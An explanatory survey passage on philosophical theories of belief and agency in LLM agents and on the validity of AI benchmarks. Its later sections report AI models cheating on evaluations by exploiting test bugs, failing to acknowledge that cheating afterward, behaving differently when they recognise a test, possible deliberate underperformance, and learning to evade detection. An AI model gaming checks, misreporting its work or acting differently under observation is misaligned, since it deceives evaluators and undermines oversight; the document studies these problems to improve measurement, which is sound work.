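Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On his view, being predictable in this way is all it takes to have beliefs, so there is no further question about whether the chess program *really* has them.

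*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses agents that other researchers built in 2023 and placed in a simulated town. Each agent combined an LLM with software that saved its observations as text, picked out the important ones and had the LLM plan the agent's day. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It talked to every resident, inviting them and asking what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal, little would unify these conversations or explain why the party took shape. They conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires on any viable theory of Dennett's kind.

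### Does anything count as a believer?

Dennett does not count a lectern as a believer, even though we could predict its behaviour perfectly by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He excludes it because we learn nothing new about it by taking the intentional stance. We already knew that it would stay put, and we chose the beliefs and desires to match.

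Dennett accepts the thermostat as a minimal case, but Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would exclude it. Bennett thinks we should speak of beliefs and desires only when they unify events that otherwise have little in common. A thermostat always turns on the boiler by closing the same switch for the same reason, so a mechanical description already unifies those events. The party organiser's invitations and questions, by contrast, have little in common except their purpose.

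Dennett thinks a thermostat has far less of a mind than a person. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so little about it makes its internal state a belief about heat. A system with many ways of sensing and acting is much harder to repurpose without changing how it works. By this standard, connecting an LLM to a calendar, a guest list and an email account makes it a clearer case of a believer, even though its parameters stay the same.

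Another worry is that we may use the intentional stance only because we don't know enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat. They wouldn't need to treat us as having beliefs, so we might seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of less intelligent observers. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, they could predict each movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But they might not notice that countless other movements would have counted as the same order and had the same effect on the market. He says that whether the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though we are free to choose whether to adopt it.

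People talk about an LLM agent's goals partly because they can't trace what the network is doing. If Dennett's reply is right, learning to trace it wouldn't show that the goals were an illusion.

### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, says that data contain a real, objective pattern if some description of them is shorter than listing them in full, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, listing the colour of every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular black bars with a few exceptions, we can describe the bars once and then list the exceptions. Locating each exception takes ten bits, because 2^10 = 1,024 is just over 900. Nine exceptions therefore take 90 bits, and the whole description is much shorter than 900 bits. If half the dots are wrong at random, this method saves nothing.

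He applies this definition to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off. This rule determines everything that happens in the grid, and nothing is hidden. But someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer in it out of trillions of cells. To predict the computer's next move, we could apply the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps, or we could ask which move would be best. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly, but it is vastly quicker. The chess player is therefore a real pattern even in a world that we understand completely.

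On this account, an LLM agent has goals only if describing it in terms of goals predicts its behaviour more efficiently than a list of what it did. We can check this, so whether the agent has goals isn't simply up to us.

### Interpreting a system from its behaviour

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language, a task he called radical interpretation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the interpreter knows only which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. The sentences a speaker holds true depend on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, so the interpreter has to work out both from the same evidence.

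Davidson's solution is a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and has beliefs broadly like the interpreter's own. If the speaker says "Es regnet" when it is raining, the interpreter assumes that the speaker believes it is raining. The interpreter then guesses that the sentence is true whenever it is raining, and tests the guess on other occasions and on other sentences that use the same words.

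The principle of charity doesn't always lead to one interpretation. If someone keeps calling emeralds "blue", they may be wrong about the colour of emeralds or may use "blue" to mean green. Similarly, if an LLM agent reports that a job is "complete" when part of it is missing, it may have a false belief, use the word loosely or want to mislead the user. More observations would often help decide between these explanations, but Davidson thought some choices would always remain. He compared them to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which doesn't make temperature any less real.

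Dennett calls the analogy between interpretations and temperature scales flawed. A Celsius reading and its Fahrenheit equivalent describe the same temperature, but two interpretations of the same person can predict different actions. Suppose one engineer thinks a coding agent wants to do what the user asked, and another thinks it wants to pass the automatic tests. Each predicts the agent's actions correctly 90% of the time, but they are wrong on different occasions. On Dennett's view, both engineers could have found equally real patterns in the agent's behavior, and there need be no deeper fact about which goal is the agent's true one.

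The engineers should still try to settle the matter, for example by giving the agent tasks in which it could pass the tests without doing what the user asked. Dennett accepts that more evidence would favour one interpretation in many cases, and claims only that it need not do so in every case.

### Starting from all the facts

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his physical history and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. The problem is to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words from these facts. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts *determine* the facts about Karl's mind, and isn't proposing a practical method. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ mentally.

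Lewis lists six principles that a solution must satisfy. One is a principle of charity, which makes allowances for Karl's evidence and training. Another requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. The other four concern his language. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating his speech as just one part of his behaviour, and then what his words mean. For an LLM agent, this would mean giving as much attention to how it uses its tools as to what it writes about its aims.

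Lewis allows less room for competing interpretations than Dennett does. When no interpretation fits all the principles perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, he accepts that several compromises may be equally good. But if two different accounts of Karl's beliefs and desires both fitted perfectly, he would conclude that we had missed a principle.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adapts Lewis's problem to AI. The task is to work out a system's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes from the computational facts about it and the relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its weights, internal activity, inputs and outputs, and history. Nobody has such complete information about a human brain, but researchers with full access to an AI system can get close to having it for that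 system.

Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that would record these attitudes over time. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. For a thermostat, it might record only that the temperature is 60 degrees and that the goal is 70. Chalmers uses "goal" and "representation" broadly, so we can keep a log for a thermostat without deciding whether it has a mind.

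A list of the concepts active in a network would not be enough. If the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete sentence about a war could be a prediction, a goal or something the system is supposing for the sake of argument.

Nobody yet has a complete theory of what makes an internal state a belief or a goal. Most theories are based on what the state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers edited an LLM so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when completing a sentence that began "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. We can know all of this and still disagree about whether the model believed the tower was in Rome, because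 we may disagree about how consistent a belief has to be.

### Choosing a frame of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. It starts from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. It argues that checking any of these conditions requires someone to make a choice first.

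| Condition | What someone has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What belongs to the system | A stick might count as part of the person using it. |
| Source of action | Which causes to include | A wall falls, but the movement began with a wrecking ball. |
| Goals | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have that as its goal. |
| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule may respond differently to different inputs without ever changing. |

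An LLM with a memory shows how these choices interact. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book dinner. It books a steakhouse, the user explains that they are vegetarian, and the software saves a note. A week later, the user makes the same request and the agent books a vegetarian restaurant. If we count the saved notes as part of the system, the system received the same request twice and changed its behaviour after experience, so it adapted. If we draw the boundary around the LLM alone, the note is part of its input, so the LLM received two different inputs. Its parameters never changed, so by a strict standard it didn't adapt.

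The boundary affects the other conditions too. An LLM without this software does nothing until someone sends it text. With the software, it can receive a new prompt after each action and continue for hours without human input. We might describe the LLM's goal as giving a good reply and the whole system's goal as arranging the dinner.

One objection is that moving the boundary only changes which object we are talking about. A car weighs more with a trailer attached, but this doesn't make weight depend on the observer. Abel and colleagues recognise that the boundary may be a special case, but say their argument doesn't depend on it alone. Their argument about goals is stronger because it applies even when everyone agrees on the object. Any behaviour fits *some* goal, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Formal measures of goal-directedness have the same problem.

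But Abel and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary. They suggest that we might choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains a system's behaviour, which is Dennett's test. If some frames predict or explain behaviour much better than others, we have a good reason to prefer them.

A measurement can depend on a frame and still be objective. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h, their velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are objective, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Agency is less well understood, since nobody has a rule for converting results between frames, and Abel and colleagues have not yet defined frames mathematically. But researchers can still state which boundary, goals and standard of adaptation they used, so others can check the result. In the dinner example,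 everyone could agree that the system with its notes adapted and that the LLM's parameters did not change.

### Is general intelligence a single quantity?

The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a starting point, although it sounds like a sceptic's joke. He thought psychologists should use this narrow definition until further observations allowed them to extend it.

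Those observations were mostly correlations. People who did well on one intelligence test tended to do well on others, so Boring concluded that the tests shared a "common factor". He compared it to power in physics, and special abilities, such as arithmetic, to the machines that use the power. Combining scores from several tests reduces the influence of special abilities because they partly cancel out. For example, suppose half the variation in each test's scores comes from the common factor and half from an unrelated special ability. In the average of ten such tests, the common factor accounts for 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 91%, of the variation.

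Boring didn't think this factor was all there was to the mind. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests. He also warned that maze-solving couldn't count as a test of animal intelligence until correlations had shown that it was one, and the same caution applies to benchmarks.

The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in Lippmann (1922), *The Mystery of the "A" Men*, that numerical results make an intelligence test look misleadingly like a ruler or a pair of scales, which measure quantities people have learned to isolate, whether in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules. In Lippmann (1922), *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, he imagined asking a committee to measure anyone's athletic capacity for a whole career with a test lasting no more than an hour. He thought that many intelligence tests were presented as doing something just as ambitious.

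AI has strengthened the case for separate abilities, because machines' abilities are more uneven than people's. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. The intelligence of such a system may be hard to judge without knowing the task, just as a toolbox is hard to judge without knowing the job.

A defender of general intelligence can reply that how we weight the abilities affects which of two systems ranks higher only when each system scores higher on at least one ability. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

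A total can also be useful even if it doesn't measure one underlying thing. A decathlon score combines running, jumping and throwing, and someone with a high score will probably do well at an unfamiliar sport that requires all three. A total benchmark score might similarly predict how well a model will do at new work. This wouldn't prove the model has a single general ability, because a total of several unrelated abilities can predict success at work that needs all of them.

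Dennett's idea of a real pattern suggests a better test. Suppose we test 50 models on 50 benchmarks, which gives 2,500 scores. We could try to reproduce those scores from only 150 numbers, using one for each model's general ability and two for each benchmark (its difficulty and how much it depends on that ability). If these numbers reproduced most of the scores closely, general ability would be a real pattern in the data, though not necessarily the only one. If we needed ten numbers for each model, it would make more sense to speak of separate abilities. Models that score well on one benchmark do tend to score well on others, but we can't tell from this alone how many numbers we need.

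## Do scores reflect ability or flaws in the test?

Whether or not there is one general ability, a model's score on a coding test can misstate how well it solves that kind of problem. A score of 80% may be too high because the model had seen the answers or got marks in a way the rules forbid. It may be too low because the marking was faulty or the model lacked the right tools. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently from how it behaves at other times.

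### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each comes from a real bug that was reported and fixed in a public software project. The model receives the bug report and the old code and must write a fix that passes automated tests it can't see. Three experts reviewed each problem before the release, and developers later used the benchmark widely.

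By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the checks required details that the problem description didn't specify. For example, one set of checks called a function by a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. Another 18.8% had checks for features that the description didn't mention.

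The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, though there may be more flawed ones among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. If those 82 were impossible and the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best models' 80.9%.

But models sometimes solved problems that should have been close to impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in one case its written reasoning drew on the release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some problems, each could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

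Faulty checks lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two errors don't cancel out. In an invented example, 80 of the 500 problems have checks that reject correct fixes. Model A can solve 75% of the sound problems and has memorised nothing, so it passes 0.75 × 420 = 315 problems, or 63%. Model B can solve 65% of the sound problems, but it has memorised the original fixes to 60 of the faulty ones, which pass the checks. It passes 0.65 × 420 + 60 = 333 problems, or about 67%, so it scores higher than Model A despite being worse at programming.

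OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but it withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

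Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but by the agents' count only 531 were sound. So it must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these passes may be deserved, because a model can correctly guess what a vague description means, but others may be undeserved, because some checks were so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied existing solutions.

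Bean and colleagues' survey showed that many benchmark makers give no evidence that their benchmarks are valid. The two SWE-bench audits show that even a benchmark checked by experts can have serious faults, which matter most once models can solve nearly all the sound problems.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's performance as a length of time instead of a percentage. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

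METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

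Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people. Models usually finish much faster, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for four hours. A model succeeds about half the time on average at tasks as long as its horizon, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

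The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at its screen. The author also warned against reading too much into a single figure. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

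Long tasks are the hardest to measure. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those and had to estimate the rest. It warned that this collection gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. It also removed 15 older tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to exploit.

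### Three results for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) used these tasks to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The result of the evaluation depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating runs.

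| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to measure whether a model can complete tasks within the rules. A client who wants work done properly would probably score runs this way. But this may understate what the model could do, since it might have been able to complete a task it cheated on without cheating.

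If cheating counts as success, the score measures the ability to pass by any means. Finding a loophole can take skill, but a different skill from the one the task is meant to test. Human completion times then become a poor guide to how hard the test is to pass, because a task that takes a programmer 20 hours may have a loophole that takes ten minutes to find.

Excluding runs in which a model cheated assumes that cheating is unrelated to whether the model would have succeeded honestly. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, excluding those runs makes it look more capable than it is. For Sol, excluding them also removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

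Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It cheats in four runs, and of the other six, it succeeds in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if we leave them out, and 70% if they count as successes. If it had been unable to cheat, its success rate might have been anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how those four runs would have gone. Someone would have to close the loophole and run the task again to narrow this range, since changing the counting rule can't do so.

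METR did not consider any of its three figures for Sol robust, so it relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would have put it far ahead of Opus 4.6, so Sol's ranking depends on which scoring rule is used.

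### How common cheating is

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of cheating in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models it examined attempted to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model means to deceive anyone. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, so AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

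When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge that they had cheated, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Because neither check is reliable, AISI has people read the records of the runs before it publishes a capability score. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published results, but its reviewers may have missed some.

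Newer models cheat at very different rates. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a test of how often AI agents cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test used 25 scenarios designed to tempt models to cheat, so these rates don't measure how often the models would cheat on an ordinary benchmark. The low rates show that frequent cheating is avoidable, and the wide range means the counting rule could affect some models' scores far more than others'.

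A low rate of detected cheating may mean that a model has stopped cheating, but METR warned in its report on Sol that a large drop in visible misbehaviour could also mean that a model has learned to evade detection.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be taking a test, matters most when the test is supposed to show what the model ordinarily does, such as whether it follows rules or what goals it pursues. Many drivers slow down when they see a police car, so their speed then is a poor guide to how fast they drive on an empty road, even if the officer measures it perfectly. A driving test has less of this problem, because someone who can't park won't manage it just because an examiner is watching.

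Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the latest figures on how often AI models mention being tested, from a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models heed warnings when acting as agents, and compared the results with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. These rates could understate how often models recognise a test, because a model might do so without writing it down.

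All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect them to behave better when they thought they were being tested. This may be because of what they thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, compared with 22.8% of runs where they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions. This explanation is plausible, because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted trick has a reason to ignore it. But these guesses weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that the test cases and real cases were only roughly matched.

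A made-up example shows how awareness alone can produce such a gap, even with the same model and correct scoring. Suppose a model heeds 50% of warnings when it suspects a test and 80% otherwise. If it suspects a test in 70% of test runs, its test score will be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59%. If it suspects a test in 15% of real jobs, it will heed 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 80% = 75.5% of warnings there.

Researchers can't correct for this by adding a fixed number of points, since a different guess about the test's purpose could push the score the other way. Awareness of being tested also complicates comparisons over time. OpenAI says it has increased with each generation of models, and that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. If a new model misbehaves less often in an old test, it may have improved or may just be better at recognising the test.

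### When failure doesn't show inability

An LLM agent's score depends partly on the software that gives it instructions and tools, and on how much text it may produce before it has to stop. When METR moved its original tasks to a different software system, two of the five models it compared did significantly worse, although the models hadn't changed. OpenAI's o3 went from a horizon of 94 minutes to 78, and GPT-4o went from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. The differences were very small on the enlarged set of tasks, so the effect was modest.

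Flaws in the test could affect scores much more when evaluators take less care. METR first tries each new model on a small, separate set of tasks, chooses software that suits the model and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. After the main runs, it checks whether the model had enough resources to do the tasks. Someone who pastes a question into a chat window and records a failure learns much less about what the model can do.

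The number of attempts also affects the score. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 74% chance of solving it at least once in six independent attempts. Whether the model "can" solve the problem depends on whether the user needs it to succeed once or reliably.

A model could also do badly on purpose. METR looked for this in its evaluation of GPT-5 by having an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped it conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. AISI later found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, which makes this kind of check less reassuring.

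Failures are harder to interpret than successes. One success shows that a system can do a task, once evaluators have ruled out memorised answers, cheating and luck, but a failure shows only that the system didn't do the task under those conditions. A claim that AI can't do something therefore needs evidence that somebody tried hard to get it to succeed.

### What private and fresh tests leave unsolved

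Test makers can address many of these complaints by writing new questions, keeping them private, having experts check them and inspecting the runs for cheating. OpenAI now recommends this approach and cites its GDPval benchmark, for which professionals write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers. Fresh private questions greatly reduce contamination, and careful audits find many faulty questions. AI is also making audits cheaper. In an audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers' judgments overlapped with those of AI agents in 74% of the cases where the agents had identified a fault.

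But outsiders can't check private questions for faults. An independent auditor can do so on their behalf, but may have to accept conditions. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on Sol before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but also says the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Using private questions also makes them less private, because evaluators have to send them to the model being tested.

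A private test may still be easy to recognise as a test. OpenAI warns that even a simulation based on real conversations can be recognisable if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the company therefore combines fixed tests with observation of real use and AI auditors that search for misbehaviour. It considers the three together stronger evidence than any one of them. The auditors can find faults that ordinary tests miss, but they can't show how often those faults occur in normal use, because they search for them deliberately.

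Private tests also tend to favour tasks that a program can mark. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, so high scores on them may not carry over to work that is harder to judge. METR has begun to test this. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. The update included some tasks that call for judgment, and models were weaker at these than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

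Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons than METR's chart would suggest. That is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the ability to do any job of that length, which METR also warns against, but it doesn't show that the horizons are wrong for METR's own tasks. Real work often has unclear aims and depends on knowledge that a newcomer lacks, so a model could do worse at it even if every test score were correct.

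### How to check a particular score

Suppose a model scores 80% on a public coding benchmark of 500 problems. The most direct way to check for contamination is to test the model on new problems of the same kind, written after its training ended. If it scores 70% on 200 of these, the standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/500 + 0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.7 percentage points. The 10-point drop is 2.7 times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new problems might be harder. Researchers could test for that with an older model whose training ended before either set was published. If the older model does equally well on both, contamination becomes the most likely explanation for the newer model's drop.

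Engineers should also examine a random sample of the answers, including ones that passed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that o3 often failed, which is a good way to find answers that were wrongly rejected but a poor way to find ones that were wrongly accepted. Reviewers can also look for cheating in the random sample and report the score under each counting rule. The choice of rule hardly matters if the scores are close, but if they are as far apart as Sol's, the evaluators need to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

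Researchers making a claim about a model's ordinary behaviour should compare the test with similar cases from real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. They can also remove the clues that make the test recognisable and see whether the result changes. To check whether the score is too low, a separate team could try to raise it with better instructions, more tools and more attempts. If a serious effort makes little difference, the original score is probably close to the model's limit on those problems, although someone may later find a better method.

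## Do different benchmarks measure one general ability?

Models that do well on a coding test usually also do well on tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. This may be because they have more of a single general ability, as many psychologists think some people do, or just because they are larger, newer, or better prepared for all of the tests.

### How psychologists infer a general factor

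In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman had already proposed the common factor that Boring saw behind people's test scores, and called it *g*. Psychologists look for such factors with factor analysis. In its simplest form, this method assumes that

score = loading × factor + error

where the loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and the error covers everything peculiar to that test. If a single factor is all that two tests share, their correlation is the product of their loadings.

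Suppose vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzle tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Vocabulary should then correlate 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.63 with puzzles, and arithmetic should correlate 0.56 with puzzles. Psychologists see only the correlations, so they calculate the loadings from them. Here the loading for vocabulary is √(0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56) = 0.9.

Three tests can't show that there is only one factor, because some set of three loadings will fit nearly any three positive correlations. Adding a fourth test makes it possible to check. Suppose puzzles have a loading of 0.7 and a memory test has a loading of 0.6. If there is only one factor, the two should have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the measured correlation is 0.70, puzzles and memory share something that the other tests lack, and we need a second factor.

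A general factor describes how the members of a group differ, so testing a single person or model cannot reveal one. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" for correlations between abilities, not for the number of abilities someone has. A model that could do everything would be general in the everyday sense even if there were no general factor among models.

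### Early studies of LLMs

Kearns describes two early attempts to apply factor analysis to LLMs. In one, published in 2023, Ryan Burnell and three co-authors analysed 29 models on the tasks in HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension explained the most variation and correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. With so few models, the analysis fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

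In 2024 Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They couldn't get an acceptable fit with separate factors from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, so they settled on one factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge, plus a general factor that affected every test. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73.

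The *ADELE technical blog* describes these results as conflicting and attributes the conflict partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests cover, and psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people.

Computer scientists had meanwhile approached the same data through scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues introduced *observational* scaling laws, which start from benchmark scores instead. They analyzed 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation. The first combination captured about 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured 96.7%. Ruan and colleagues treated a model's values on these three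 combinations as its capabilities. They assumed that, within a family of similar models, each value rises steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Using weaker models' results, they predicted stronger models' performance on more complex tasks more accurately than they could from computation or parameter counts alone.

### How size can create a correlation

Both methods could mistake a model's size for an ability. Suppose three models take tests of arithmetic and French vocabulary, and earlier studies of many other models have shown what score to expect at each size. (The numbers are invented.)

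| Parameters | Arithmetic score | Expected | Difference | French score | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 33 | 30 | +3 | 22 | 20 | +2 |
| 10 billion | 50 | 50 | 0 | 36 | 40 | −4 |
| 100 billion | 67 | 70 | −3 | 62 | 60 | +2 |

The arithmetic and French scores have a correlation of 0.99, so they seem to measure nearly the same ability. To remove the effect of model size, we correlate the differences between each model's scores and the scores expected for its size. We multiply each model's arithmetic difference by its French difference and add the products, which gives (3 × 2) + (0 × −4) + (−3 × 2) = 0, so the correlation is zero. Once we know a model's size, knowing its arithmetic score doesn't help us predict its French score.

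### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns tested this explanation on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models that closed in March 2025. The data cover 4,395 models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, working out logical formulas and tracking objects as people swap them.

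The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the effect of size, it was still 0.48. So size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but not most of it.

An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the tasks' shared variation. Model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was largely a proxy for size, and built a "structured capabilities model" to separate ability from size. In it, size influences several underlying abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some error for each task. Ordinary factor analysis doesn't include size. Because observational scaling laws leave out the task error, they can treat a quirk of one benchmark as part of an ability.

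Kearns also assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases, because a score can't go above 100% or, on average, below the level of guessing. To compare predictions, Kearns hid one task at a time, fitted each method to the weakest 80% of models on that task, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%.

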